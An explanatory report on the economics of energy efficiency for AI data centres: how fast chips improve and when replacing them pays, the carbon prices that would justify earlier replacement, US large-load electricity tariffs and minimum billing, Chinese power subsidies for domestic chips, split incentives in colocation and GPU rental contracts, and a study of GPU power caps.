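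The gap narrows as the old chip ages, because newer chips do more work for their price. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues estimated how quickly chips improve, using 18 MLPerf benchmarks. Most measure how long a system takes to train a given AI model, and three are scientific applications. The hardware dates from 2018 to 2024 and includes chips from NVIDIA, Google, Huawei, Graphcore and Intel. For each benchmark, they took the fastest and the most energy-efficient results for each year's chips and fitted an exponential trend.

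Speed rose by 74% a year on average and energy efficiency by 43%, close to the 40% that Epoch AI estimated from data sheets. Chip prices rose by about 24% a year. The gains varied widely between types of work. Energy efficiency doubled every ten months for fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 70B, but only every 69 months for ResNet, an older image classifier.

A rough calculation shows what the average trends mean for an owner of H100s. It assumes the study's electricity price of $0.15 per kWh, its PUE of 1.25, and an H100 that constantly draws its rated 700 watts. The owner replaces the H100 with a newer chip. The first column gives both how many years newer that chip is and how many years the owner uses it.

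| Years between generations | New hardware per H100 replaced | Electricity saved | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8,600 | $3,500 | −$5,100 |
| 5 | $6,100 | $4,800 | −$1,300 |
| 6 | $4,400 | $6,100 | +$1,700 |

This agrees with the study's own result that the average improvement gives owners a reason to replace AI hardware every six years. For 72% of the benchmarks, owners had no financial reason to replace hardware in less than four years, and for half of them even six years was too short. (The paper's abstract uses the same 72% for the share of cases in which hardware improvements lag behind the growth in demand, which is a separate finding.)

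Whether efficiency pays off for a particular owner depends on the workload. In Virginia, replacing an A100 with a B200 on a four-year cycle doesn't pay off for training BERT, a small language model from 2018, but it does for fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, where newer systems have improved much faster.

The trends probably overstate the case for buying new chips. MLPerf entrants also improve their software between rounds, and an owner could get some of that gain by updating the software on old chips. The trends for two of the 18 benchmarks also rest on only two results each, so a line fits them perfectly whatever the true trend is.

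### The carbon price needed for earlier replacement

Replacing hardware sooner would often reduce emissions even when it loses money. At the average rate of improvement, a chip four years newer does the same work with about a quarter of the electricity. Manufacturing the new chip also causes emissions, but these are small by comparison unless the grid is very clean. At the world's average carbon intensity, replacing chips every four years would lower total emissions for all 18 benchmarks if the amount of work stayed the same.

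Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues therefore calculated what price on carbon would make earlier replacement profitable. The charge raises the cost of electricity according to the emissions from generating it:

$$\text{new electricity price}=\text{old price}+\text{carbon price}\times\text{carbon intensity}$$

A five-year cycle would need an average carbon price of $87 per tonne of CO₂, and a four-year cycle would need $512. The losses in the rough calculation imply prices of about $105 and $550, so the study's results follow fairly directly from its trends. At the world average of 400 grams of CO₂ per kWh, a carbon price of $87 per tonne adds 3.5 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour.

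The study also covers what it would take to absorb the growth in demand without raising emissions. In the middle scenario, based on projections by the International Energy Agency, demand for computation grows 6.63-fold over four years. The paper's text gives this as growth per year, but its table shows the four-year period, which matches the assumed growth of about 60% a year.

Current trends would allow computation to grow only 4.1-fold in four years at constant emissions. Designers could allow more growth by giving up some chip speed for efficiency. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues assume that this trade is possible as long as energy multiplied by running time stays the same. The new chip would then be 5.3 times as fast and 7.2 times as efficient as today's, instead of 9.2 times as fast and 4.2 times as efficient. An operator would need 72% more of these slower chips for the same work.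 At the prices used in the rough calculation, the operator would spend about $6,200 more on hardware per H100 replaced to save about 3,100 kWh, or $2 for every kilowatt-hour saved. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues estimate that a carbon price of about $4,450 per tonne would make this worthwhile.

The table compares these thresholds with actual carbon prices, which the study took from the World Bank in April 2025. The last column applies each price to the server in the worked example, assuming that electricity costs $0.08 per kWh before the carbon charge and that rent stays the same.

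| | Dollars per tonne of CO₂ | Added dollars per kWh | Electricity as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average carbon price worldwide | 32 | 0.013 | 5.6% |
| Needed for a five-year cycle | 87 | 0.035 | 6.9% |
| Highest carbon price, in Uruguay | 167 | 0.067 | 8.8% |
| Needed for a four-year cycle | 512 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Needed for chips that absorb demand growth | 4,450 | 1.78 | 112% |

Some existing carbon prices are high enough to bring about a five-year cycle, though the price needed is almost three times the average. A four-year cycle would take three times the highest existing price, which is Uruguay's. Uruguay's price would have little effect on data centres there, because nearly all the country's electricity comes from renewable sources. No plausible carbon price would bring about the design that requires $4,450 per tonne, since at that price electricity for the server in the worked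 example would cost more than the server's entire current rent.

A much smaller charge can matter to a buyer who needs new chips anyway, because it only has to outweigh the difference in cost between the options. In the BERT test, Graphcore's Bow chip gives slightly more computation per dollar over four years than the B200, but the B200 gives four times as much per tonne of CO₂. A carbon price of $13 per tonne would make the B200 the cheaper choice.

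### How far the thresholds apply

The thresholds assume that the chips run at full capacity all year, which is roughly true of a dedicated training cluster but not of most inference servers. A chip that is idle for half the year uses less electricity, so replacing it saves less, while the new chip costs the same. Earlier replacement would then require a higher carbon price.

Where Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues had no energy measurements, they used the chip's rated power. This can be too high, because chips often draw less than their rating, or too low, because the rest of the server uses power too. The server in the worked example uses 1.59 kW per GPU including cooling, compared with 0.875 kW in the rough calculation, but its electricity costs $0.08 per kWh instead of $0.15. These differences almost cancel out, so assuming the same trends, replacement would again start to pay after six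 years.

Electricity prices vary much more between countries than between these two examples. The study uses 6 cents per kWh for Russia, 8 cents for China, 18 cents for the United States and 46 cents for Italy. The US figure is more than twice the 8.34 cents that Epoch AI derives from industrial rates in the states where companies build data centres, so an American operator paying the industrial rate would have less reason to replace its hardware than the study suggests. Prices also aren't always high where replacement would do the most for the climate. Switzerland's expensive electricity encourages operators to replace hardware often, although its grid is already very clean. Electricity in China is cheap, which discourages frequent replacement even though the grid emits more than ten times as much per kilowatt-hour as Switzerland's.

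The comparison between old and new chips also assumes that the operator can get as much power as it wants. If power is limited, a more efficient chip lets the operator do more work at the same site, and that extra work can be worth far more than the electricity saved. The model includes only the charge for kilowatt-hours, but many data centres also pay for peak or reserved kilowatts, so their savings would depend on their tariff.

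## What do electricity tariffs charge data centres for?

A large customer's bill includes a fixed monthly customer charge, an energy charge per kWh, and a demand charge per kilowatt of peak or reserved demand. Utilities also add riders, which are surcharges for particular costs such as fuel. Some contracts set a minimum payment, which the customer owes however little electricity it uses, and a fee for leaving early.

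The bill also covers the cost of the network. Power lines and substations must be big enough for a site's peak demand, so utilities recover much of that cost through demand charges.

*Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied five American tariffs to the same hypothetical 25 MW data centre. Its load factor, the ratio of average to peak draw, was 89%. The last column below follows from the paper's average charges.

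| Tariff | Demand charge, dollars per kW per year | Energy charge, cents per kWh | Riders and other charges, cents per kWh | Demand charge's share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion GS-4, Virginia | 140 | 3.26 | 1.49 | 27% |
| Dominion GS-5, Virginia | 244 | 3.36 | 1.49 | 39% |
| Georgia Power | None | 9.43 | None | 0% |
| ComEd, Illinois | 383 | 2.91 | 1.04 | 55% |
| Oncor, Texas | 44 | 6.67 | 0.92 | 7% |

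Customer charges are at most $2,333 of monthly bills that exceed $1 million. In Illinois and Texas, customers buy electricity on the market and the utility only delivers it, so Feng and colleagues estimated the cost of supply from wholesale prices. The shares are approximate. The average charges imply that Georgia Power's bill is the highest of the five, but Feng and colleagues report that ComEd's is the highest.

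### What each charge rewards

A flat price per kWh rewards every kWh saved, whatever work the customer did with it. If *p* is the price, *W* the amount of computing work and *η* the work done per kWh, then

$$\text{energy charge}=p\times\frac{W}{\eta}$$

Doubling *η* or halving *W* halves the charge. At 8 cents per kWh, the server in the worked example uses $1.02 of electricity an hour, including cooling. Software that did the same work with half the energy would save 51 cents an hour. Switching the server off every other hour would save the same amount on average, but would halve its output. Software that doubled the output at the same power would save nothing, although it too would double computation per joule.

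The reward for each kilowatt-hour saved can also be smaller than the average price. Georgia Power's price per kWh falls as consumption rises, so a customer that saves electricity avoids its cheapest kilowatt-hours.

A demand charge rewards a low peak. Evergy's *Large Load Power Service* (2025), a Kansas tariff for sites of at least 75 MW, defines the peak as the highest demand in any 15 minutes of the month. Suppose a site draws a steady 90 MW in a winter month, apart from one 15-minute spell at 100 MW. The spell adds $22 to the energy charge, for an extra 2,500 kWh, and $208,000 to the demand charge. The operator therefore has a strong reason to prevent such spells, but it can do so without using less electricity over the month.

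### Why utilities don't price computation

A utility meters electricity where the site connects to the grid, so it can't tell whether the servers are training a model or idling. It could ask customers to report their output, but they would have a reason to exaggerate, and checking would require access to their server records.

Computation is also not a uniform product that a tariff could price. An H100 can do 30 times as many operations per joule in 8-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, and the energy used per token depends on the model and on how busy the server is. A discount per FLOP would therefore reward customers for using lower-precision arithmetic, and a discount per token would reward them for using smaller models.

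Regulators set rates according to the costs that each group of customers causes, so computation would be an odd basis for a rate even with perfect information. A megawatt of servers needs the same power lines whether the servers are idle or busy. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) created the GS-5 class for customers with a demand of at least 25 MW and a load factor of at least 75%, citing cost causation and patterns of use. A study of Dominion's costs had found that the company earned a return of 6.28% from the customers who would move into GS-5, lower than from any other class except outdoor lighting. It earned 20.75% from the customers who would stay in GS-4.

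Regulators can still treat data centres differently from factories of the same size. EPRI, an electricity research institute, quotes the Ohio regulator's view that data centres pose "a different type of risk" and a greater one. This distinction is based on the chance that data centres will leave or use less power than planned, not on their computing.

### Large-load tariffs in the United States

Many utilities now have separate tariffs for very large customers. NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* counts 77 such tariffs and service rules at 60 utilities as of 31 March 2026. Regulators had approved 51, and the other 26 were proposals.

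Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, analysed 55 large-load tariffs and frameworks in *Electricity Rate Designs for Large Loads* (2026). According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, the size at which they apply ranges from 0.3 MW to 150 MW. The median minimum contract is 12 years in tariffs proposed since 2025 and five years in earlier ones. Monthly demand charges, minimum billing and collateral are now established practice. Newer tariffs increasingly add exit fees and schedules for how fast a customer must reach its full demand. Martucci (2026), in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*, reports that the average qualifying size has risen sharply since early 2025. None of the provisions in the summary depends on how much computing a customer gets from its electricity.

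Three tariffs show the typical terms. The Ohio column comes from AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*.

| | Evergy, Kansas | AEP Ohio | Dominion GS-5, Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 75 MW | 25 MW | 25 MW |
| Minimum term | 12 years, plus up to 5 to build up demand | 8 years, plus up to 4 to build up demand | 14 years, including up to 4 to build up demand |
| Minimum billing, as a share of contracted demand | 80% | Up to 85% | 85% for the network, 60% for generation |
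| Reduction without a fee | 10% or 25 MW, whichever is less, after five years | None, but another customer may take over up to 25% | 20%, with 36 months' notice |
| Exit fee | Minimum bills for the rest of the term | Three years of minimum charges, once five years have passed at full demand | Minimum charges for the rest of the term |
| Collateral | Two years of minimum bills | Half of all minimum charges over the term | $1.5 million per MW |

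Customers with strong credit can avoid or reduce the collateral in all three. Some utilities set higher minimum bills. Colorado Springs Utilities' *Large Load Rate Sheet* allows a minimum of 100% of the contracted demand and energy, in which case a customer that uses less than it contracted for saves nothing.

### A 100 MW customer that needs only 70 MW

Suppose a data centre in Kansas has contracted for 100 MW and draws that much all year. It then finds a way to do the same work with a steady 70 MW. Under Evergy's tariff, the demand it pays for each month is

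$$D_{\text{billed}}=\max(D_{\text{peak}},\ 0.8\times D_{\text{contract}})$$

The contract sets a floor of 80 MW, so the customer pays for 10 MW that it no longer uses. The demand charge is $22.985 per kW in each of the four summer months and $20.817 in the other eight, or $258 per kW over a year. The energy charge is 0.872 cents per kWh. The figures below leave out riders and assume that the site connects at transmission voltage and that a year has passed since the change.

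| Charge, million dollars per year | At 100 MW | At 70 MW | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 25.85 | 20.68 | 5.17 |
| Energy | 7.64 | 5.35 | 2.29 |
| Grid and customer charges | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Total | 33.68 | 26.18 | 7.50 |

The customer uses 30% less electricity and its bill falls by 22%. Without the minimum, the saving would be $10.1 million, so the minimum reduces the saving by about a quarter.

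The loss comes entirely from the last 10 MW. Between 100 and 80 MW, the customer saves 3.8 cents for each kWh it cuts. Below 80 MW, where the minimum applies, it saves only the energy charge of 0.872 cents, so the incentive is 77% smaller.

Riders would change these numbers, because the base rates alone come to less than half of the 8 cents per kWh in the worked example. If riders made up the difference, a 30% cut in electricity would reduce the bill by 26% if the customer paid them per kWh, or by 21% if it paid them per kilowatt with the same 80% floor, so the customer would keep most of the benefit either way.

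After five years, the customer can recover part of the loss by lowering its contracted demand by 10 MW for free, if it gives two years' notice. The floor then drops to 72 MW, and the saving on the base rates rises to 28%. If the customer left altogether with eight years remaining, the exit fee would be about $167 million before riders, although Evergy promises reasonable efforts to reduce it, for instance by finding another user for the capacity.

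All of these savings are small compared with the value of the computing. A 100 MW site could hold about 7,800 of the servers in the worked example, which together would rent for $1.46 billion a year. The $7.5 million saving is 0.5% of that. The operator would probably earn far more by filling the spare 30 MW with more servers, if it had customers for them.

The same cut would have a slightly different effect in Ohio. AEP Ohio's formula sets a minimum of 82.5 MW for a 100 MW customer, but the customer must also pay for at least 85% of its highest billed demand in the past 11 months. It would therefore pay for 85 MW at first and 82.5 MW later. The minimum is a smaller share of the contract for smaller sites, at 19.25 MW, or 64%, for a 30 MW contract.

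Minimum billing penalises only the savings that a customer makes after it signs. A developer that plans an efficient site can contract for 70 MW and pay for only that much. But contracts are long compared with the life of a chip. If efficiency improves at the usual 40% a year, chips twelve years newer would do the same work with less than 2% of the power. Hardly any operator will keep its workload constant for that long, so the minimum will matter most to operators whose workload grows more slowly than their chips' efficiency.

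### Protecting other customers

Minimum payments are meant to protect other customers when a large customer doesn't use the capacity built for it. A utility may spend years building power lines and power stations for a data centre, and their cost hardly falls if the site draws 70 MW instead of 100 MW. If the data centre doesn't pay for the unused capacity, other customers may have to. CoBank's *The state of large load rate design* points out that utilities have faced this problem before, when communities suffered from stranded assets, meaning equipment that no longer earned back its cost.

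To address this concern, Kansas designed its tariff to recover Evergy's full cost of serving large customers, so that nobody else subsidises them, according to KCLY Radio's *KCC Approves New Power Rate Plan for Large Energy Users*. In Ohio, the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel (OCC), which represents households, supports the minimum for the same reason. OCC's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) adds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement behind the tariff and proposed an alternative that would have shifted more costs onto households. It describes the minimum as "at least 85%" of contracted capacity, but AEP Ohio's formula caps the contract-based minimum at 85%.

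Firm commitments also discourage developers from reserving power for projects they may never build. *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (Marietta Times, 2026) quotes the utility as saying that developers of more speculative projects did not sign contracts once they had to commit money. The utility is defending its own tariff, but one would expect this result when reserving capacity becomes expensive. Such terms haven't driven large customers away everywhere. *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026) reports a new agreement with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company.

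Manufacturers in Ohio disagree that the minimum protects them. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) objects that neither AEP nor the regulator provided an analysis showing that other customers needed the protection. The association's expert testified that the tariff could create several billion dollars in new costs. The association also notes that AEP told investors contractual minimums were helping to raise its revenue. AEP's statement shows that the minimums bring in money, but not whether other customers pay more or less as a result.

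The protection is most valuable where nobody else wants the capacity. Where other data centres are waiting for a connection, the utility could soon resell 30 MW that an efficient customer no longer needs. The tariffs partly allow for this. Dominion lets a GS-5 customer give up another 30% of its capacity if someone else takes it over. AEP Ohio can transfer up to 25% of a customer's capacity to another customer, but both have to declare that no money changed hands beyond the cost of the transfer. A customer that frees capacity through efficiency can therefore stop paying for it but can't sell it.

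Patel (2026), in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*, reports that the White House expanded a pledge on data centre costs in July 2026 while Congress pursued legislation. Both efforts aim to keep large data centres from shifting their grid costs onto other customers. A company can meet that goal by paying its full share of those costs, however little computing it gets from each kWh.

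### Payment for flexibility

Utilities increasingly want data centres to be flexible, which means drawing less power from the grid when it is scarce, such as on a hot afternoon. CloudHQ, a data centre company, describes flexibility as reducing a site's contribution to peak demand or moving its consumption to hours with spare capacity. Flexibility is easy to confuse with efficiency, which means using less energy for the same work.

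*Large Loads* (Frick and Lam, 2025) lists flexibility provisions as a separate element of large-load tariffs. Evergy's tariff index for western Missouri (2026) also lists a rider for demand response (cutting consumption on request) separately from the large-load rate. A faster connection can be worth more to a developer than a discount. The Virginia State Corporation Commission encouraged Dominion to consider faster connections for large customers that meet certain criteria, including flexibility. In *Data centers don't need special treatment to get power faster*, Madaeni (2026) argues for a clearer path to service for projects whose demand is predictable and controllable. Madaeni runs a company that sells software for managing data centre batteries and would benefit from such a rule.

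Flexibility can slightly increase the energy a job needs. The Brookhaven server drew 7.92 kW while training a model and 1.86 kW while idle. If an operator paused a 24-hour training job on 1,000 such servers for two hours, their draw would fall by 6.1 MW, which may greatly help the grid. But the job would still need 190 MWh, and the servers would use another 3.7 MWh while they waited, so energy per operation would rise by 2%. Running on batteries for those two hours also uses extra energy, because a battery returns less than it takes in. Slowing the chips instead of stopping them might save some energy per operation, but payments for flexibility don't depend on whether it does.

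Paying data centres for each megawatt they cut can favour the less efficient site. Suppose two data centres do the same work, one drawing 100 MW and the other 70 MW, and each can halve its draw for an hour. The less efficient site would be paid for cutting 50 MW and the other for cutting 35 MW, although the efficient site draws 30 MW less the rest of the year.

### China's discounts for domestic chips

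Government support in China has rewarded efficient buildings and, more recently, offset the cost of inefficient chips. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* reports that Beijing's city government has given financial support to data centres that improve their PUE. This encourages better cooling but not better chips. In the earlier example, better chips cut a site's electricity use by 17% but raised its PUE from 1.20 to 1.25. If that site paid 8 cents per kWh and its city charged extra above a PUE of 1.20, a surcharge of 1.6 cents per kWh would cancel the saving on its electricity bill.

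In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that local governments had increased subsidies that cut electricity bills by up to half for some of China's largest data centres. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) adds that the subsidies favour sites with domestic chips, and that Beijing had banned certain NVIDIA chips in September. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) quotes the newspaper's report that technology companies had complained about the cost of using less efficient chips from suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon. Reuters' *China Offers Tech Giants Cheap Power to Boost Domestic AI Chips* (2025) lists ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the beneficiaries. All three articles draw on the Financial Times report, which relied on people familiar with the matter, so they don't independently confirm it.

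Whether the discount makes up for the chips depends on how inefficient they are. Wccftech, a technology news site, gives the Financial Times' figure as 30–50% less power-efficient than the H20, a less powerful chip that NVIDIA made for China under American export limits. It names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia among the provinces offering the subsidies. If *d* is the discount and *s* is the shortfall in work per joule, the electricity bill compared with H20s at full price is

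$$\frac{1-d}{1-s}$$

| Discount | Chips 30% less efficient | Chips 50% less efficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.00 |

A 50% discount therefore just offsets the shortfall if the chips are 50% less efficient. If they are 30% less efficient, the operator's bill is 29% lower than with H20s. A 25% discount isn't enough in either case. If the figure instead means that domestic chips use 30–50% more electricity for the same work, a 50% discount would make the bill 25–35% lower than with H20s. Domestic chips would compare less favourably with NVIDIA's newer chips, which are more efficient than the H20.

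The discount also changes what an operator gains by saving energy. Suppose a site uses 100 GWh a year on domestic chips and pays 4 cents per kWh, half the 8-cent Chinese price in the study of hardware replacement, for a bill of $4 million. If it switched to foreign chips that did the same work with 60 GWh, it would lose the discount and pay $4.8 million, which is 20% more for 40% less electricity. The ban leaves many operators with little choice of chips, so the discount probably acts more as compensation than as a reason to choose domestic ones. Operators still save money by making those chips more efficient, but only half as much per kWh as they would without the discount.

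## Who gains from saving electricity under hosting, rental and per-token contracts?

The company that pays for the electricity often doesn't decide how the servers run. The owner of a data centre may rent space to a cloud company, which rents its GPUs by the hour to a developer, which sells tokens to the public. The contracts between them determine who pays for the electricity, and so who gains when someone uses less of it. A split incentive exists when the party able to save energy doesn't gain from saving it.

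| Arrangement | Chooses hardware and settings | Pays for electricity | Keeps a saving on the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-operator | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Colocation, metered power | Tenant | Tenant, through the landlord | Tenant |
| Colocation, flat rate per reserved kW | Tenant | Landlord | Landlord |
| GPU-hour rental | Cloud company chooses the hardware, customer many of the settings | Cloud company | Cloud company |
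| Per-token sale | Seller | Seller, if it owns the servers | Seller, if it owns the servers |

### Owner-operators

A company that owns its buildings, servers and models keeps whatever it saves on electricity, but the department that chooses the servers may not be the one that pays the bill. Klemick, Kopits and Wolverton (2017) held focus groups and interviews with data centre managers to learn why companies pass up energy-saving investments that would pay for themselves. This split between departments was among the most common barriers, along with uncertainty about how new technology would perform and worries about interrupting service. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how much energy is wasted as a result. It also predates the AI boom, and a company that spends billions on AI servers may watch running costs more closely.

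### Colocation with metered power

The tenant decides how to run its servers, while the landlord runs the cooling and the power supply. Rogers (2025), in *Retail vs wholesale*, a note for the Uptime Institute, explains that customers who rent a whole suite or more often prefer to pay for the power they actually use. They pay a fixed fee based on the maximum power capacity, plus the metered electricity of their servers at the price the landlord pays. For cooling, the contract may multiply the metered power by an agreed "design PUE":

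$$\text{electricity charge}=\text{price}\times E_{\text{servers}}\times\text{PUE}_{\text{design}}$$

With a design PUE of 1.25, the tenant pays $1.02 an hour for the electricity of the server in the worked example, and saves 10 cents an hour if it cuts the server's draw by 1 kW. If the landlord improves the cooling so that the actual PUE falls to 1.15, the tenant still pays $1.02 and the landlord keeps 8 cents an hour. This is the best colocation arrangement for efficiency because each side gains from improving the equipment it controls.

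When a tenant uses only a small part of its hall, the actual PUE rises above the design value and the landlord loses money under the formula. Some contracts therefore add a "utilization factor" to the charge, which reduces the tenant's savings.

Other contracts pass the landlord's electricity costs on to the tenant. The Energy Mag's *$737M Revenue vs. $6M Free Cash Flow* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave reimburses its landlord Core Scientific for electricity. The reimbursement raises Core Scientific's revenue but not its profit. If it also covers electricity for cooling, Core Scientific gains nothing from a better PUE, even though it would have to pay for the new cooling equipment.

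A landlord may also be unable to turn a tenant's saving into a lower bill for itself. Equinix, a large colocation company, warns in its annual report for 2025 that it must sometimes commit to buying power before a data centre is fully operational. The demand charge causes a similar problem because it depends on the whole site's peak. No tenant knows what the others are drawing, and a tenant that pays only for kilowatt-hours has no reason to avoid the peak. Islam, Mahmud and colleagues (2015), in *Paying to Save*, identify this lack of coordination as a major barrier to cutting costs in colocation and propose that landlords reward tenants for helping.

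### Colocation at a flat rate

Smaller colocation customers typically pay a fixed fee for space and a maximum power draw, which also covers their electricity and cooling. If such a tenant finds settings that cut the example server's draw from 10.2 kW to 8.2 kW, the site's power use, including cooling, falls by 2.5 kW and the landlord saves about $1,750 a year. The tenant saves nothing, and if the settings slow the server down, only the tenant bears that loss.

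Exceeding the reserved maximum can trip a breaker and shut the servers down, so Rogers expects these tenants to reserve more than they need. Some landlords therefore sell more capacity than they could supply if every tenant used its full reservation.

Large leases often set rent per kilowatt of committed power too, sometimes combined with a charge for space, according to the law firm Torys (2026). Some tenants also pay separately for electricity. Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* (2026) advises both sides to state in the contract whether billing follows reserved capacity or actual use.

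Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, contains a lease of six data halls to CoreWeave. For each hall, the lease defines an "Electricity Demand Threshold", the power available to CoreWeave's equipment, measured at the units that distribute electricity within the hall. CoreWeave pays a base rent, and everything else it owes under the lease is "Additional Rent". The lease also provides for CoreWeave to host other companies' equipment in the halls, which would separate the people running the machines from the electricity bill by one more contract.

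A tenant that becomes more efficient usually can't hand back the power it no longer needs. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) explains that many developers finance data centres with bonds, which rating agencies judge largely by the lease. Leases commonly have an initial term of 15 years, and a right to reduce the leased power weakens the rating because it makes the rent less certain. Bonds get the best ratings when the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance, so that the landlord receives a fixed rent. Clifford Chance doesn't list electricity among these costs, but a landlord seeking predictable income has the same reason to pass it on. If the tenant pays for electricity, only the tenant has a reason to save it.

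### Cold server rooms

Room temperature affects both parties' energy use, and contracts often fix it at an inefficient level. *Colocation Data Centers*, a page from the US government's Better Buildings Solution Center, says that service agreements often set stricter temperature and humidity limits than those recommended by ASHRAE, the engineering society that issues the usual guidelines. Bisnow, a property news outlet, reports that data centre operators blame their largest tenants, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, for the strict limits. The operators aren't neutral, since they would gain from looser limits, but the tenants do have a financial reason to refuse them.

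Suppose a warmer room lets the landlord cut cooling by 0.5 kW per server, while the server's fans draw 0.2 kW more, so the site uses 0.3 kW less overall. The fans are on the tenant's meter, so with a design PUE of 1.25 the tenant pays for another 0.25 kW, or 2 cents an hour, and its equipment runs hotter. The landlord gains 4.4 cents an hour, including the tenant's 2 cents. It could offer the tenant half of that gain and both would be slightly better off, but they would have to renegotiate the contract over a few hundred dollars per server a year.

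### Renting GPUs by the hour

According to Lockwood, CoreWeave in practice rents out whole clusters for fixed terms averaging four years, and customers pay 15–25% of the contract price in advance. If a customer uses less electricity, CoreWeave's costs fall but the customer's payment stays the same.

Hourly prices do reward savings that come from working faster. In the Brookhaven test of an image classifier, larger batches cut the server's energy use from 123 to 30 kWh and its running time from almost 27 hours to about five. At the rent in the worked example, this would have saved the customer about $466, even though the customer doesn't pay for electricity directly. The owner would have saved about $9 of electricity, including cooling.

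McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, surveyed how six specialised AI cloud companies and four general cloud providers bill their customers.

| Provider | Time or unit billed | What the charge counts |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Hours or seconds | GPU, processor and memory separately |
| Lambda | Hours or minutes | GPU, processor and memory separately |
| RunPod | Seconds | GPU, processor and memory separately |
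| Modal | Seconds | GPU, processor and memory separately |
| Together | Tokens or hours | Tokens and hardware |
| Fireworks | Tokens or seconds | Tokens |
| Amazon | Seconds or tokens | Hardware and tokens |
| Google | Seconds or tokens | Hardware and tokens |
| Microsoft | Hours or tokens | Hardware and tokens |
| Oracle | Hours | Hardware bundles and characters of text |

The survey lists no charge for energy at any of the ten. Even separate charges for the GPU, the processor and the memory depend on how long the customer holds each one, not on how much power it draws. The survey covers published pricing, but large AI developers negotiate their own contracts, some of which may include an energy charge.

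McDougall and colleagues argue that a flat hourly price makes light users subsidise heavy ones, who draw more power. On one eight-GPU server, use of individual resources such as memory bandwidth varied up to 45-fold between workloads. But the electricity subsidy is small. Including cooling, electricity for the Brookhaven server costs about 61 cents an hour more when it is training than when it is idle, which is 3% of the $21.20 hourly rent in the worked example. A provider therefore loses little by ignoring the difference. On servers that several customers share, heavy use also takes capacity that the provider could sell to someone else, which probably costs it more than the extra electricity.

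### The Joule Point study

The split incentive is clearest for a power cap, a software limit on the watts a GPU may draw. The default cap is the GPU's full rated power, and customers who rent a whole machine or a virtual one can generally lower it. A lower cap slows the GPU but can reduce the energy each job needs.

In *The Joule Point*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) looked for the cap that minimises energy per inference. They ran 20 models on four types of NVIDIA GPU: the T4, L4, A10G and A100. They tested eight caps on each card and measured its power 20 times a second, along with its output. Fifteen of the models were convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images. The others were three image classifiers of a newer kind, the main network of an image generator and the decode phase of a language model.

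| | A10G (rated 300 W) | A100 (rated 400 W) |
|---|---|---|
| Best cap, as a share of rated power | 43% | 46% |
| Energy saved per inference | 31% | 29% |
| Time per request | 1.22 times as long | 1.24 times as long |
| Best cap, counting 100–200 W per GPU for the rest of the server | 52% | 57% |
| Energy saved on that basis | 10–16% | 12–18% |

Capping the A100 at 46% of its rated 400 watts made each inference take 1.24 times as long. If the uncapped card had been drawing its full 400 watts, each inference would then have used 57% as much energy as before. Apartsin and Aperstein measured a smaller saving, with each inference using 71% as much energy. This implies that the uncapped card was drawing only about 80% of its rating.

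One cap suited almost every model. With a single cap for all 20 models, energy use was on average 0.9% higher on the A100 and 0.4% higher on the A10G than with the best cap for each model, so an operator could set the cap once and leave it. A single cap worked this well only when the cards were busy, because the best cap varied more between models at light load.

The main results come from only two types of card. The L4, a 72-watt card, used the least energy at a power below the lowest cap it accepts, and slowing the clock to reach that point saved a median of 8%. The T4's range of power caps was too narrow to analyse. None of the cards was an H100, and only one of the 20 workloads was a language model, so the savings for a modern chatbot could be quite different.

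### Why the best cap is below full power

A chip's clock sets how many steps it performs per second. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and the power used by the chip's switching circuits is proportional to the clock rate times the square of the voltage. The last few percent of speed therefore take a lot of extra power. But the chip also draws its static power for the whole job, so running very slowly wastes energy too. Apartsin and Aperstein describe the two effects with

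$$P=P_0+a\,\theta^{\beta}$$

Here *θ* is the speed as a share of the maximum, *P*₀ is the power that doesn't depend on speed, *a* is the extra power at full speed, and *β* describes how steeply power rises. Across 173 sets of measurements, this formula accounted for a median of 98.6% of the variation in power, compared with 84.4% for a straight line.

A job that takes one hour at full speed takes 1/*θ* hours at speed *θ*, so its energy is

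$$E=\frac{P}{\theta}=\frac{P_0}{\theta}+a\,\theta^{\beta-1}$$

The first term falls as the card speeds up and the second rises. Energy is lowest where the slope is zero:

$$-\frac{P_0}{\theta^2}+a(\beta-1)\,\theta^{\beta-2}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\theta^{\beta}=\frac{P_0}{a(\beta-1)}$$

Putting this back into the formula for power gives the best cap:

$$P^{*}=P_0\,\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}$$

Suppose that half of the power at full speed is fixed, so *P*₀ = *a* = 0.5, and that *β* = 8. Then *θ*⁸ = 1/7, which gives a speed of 0.78. The best cap is 0.57 of full power, and the job uses 0.57/0.78 = 0.73 of the energy it would use at full speed. This 27% saving is close to the measured savings, though the cap is higher. At half speed, the card would use slightly more energy than at full speed.

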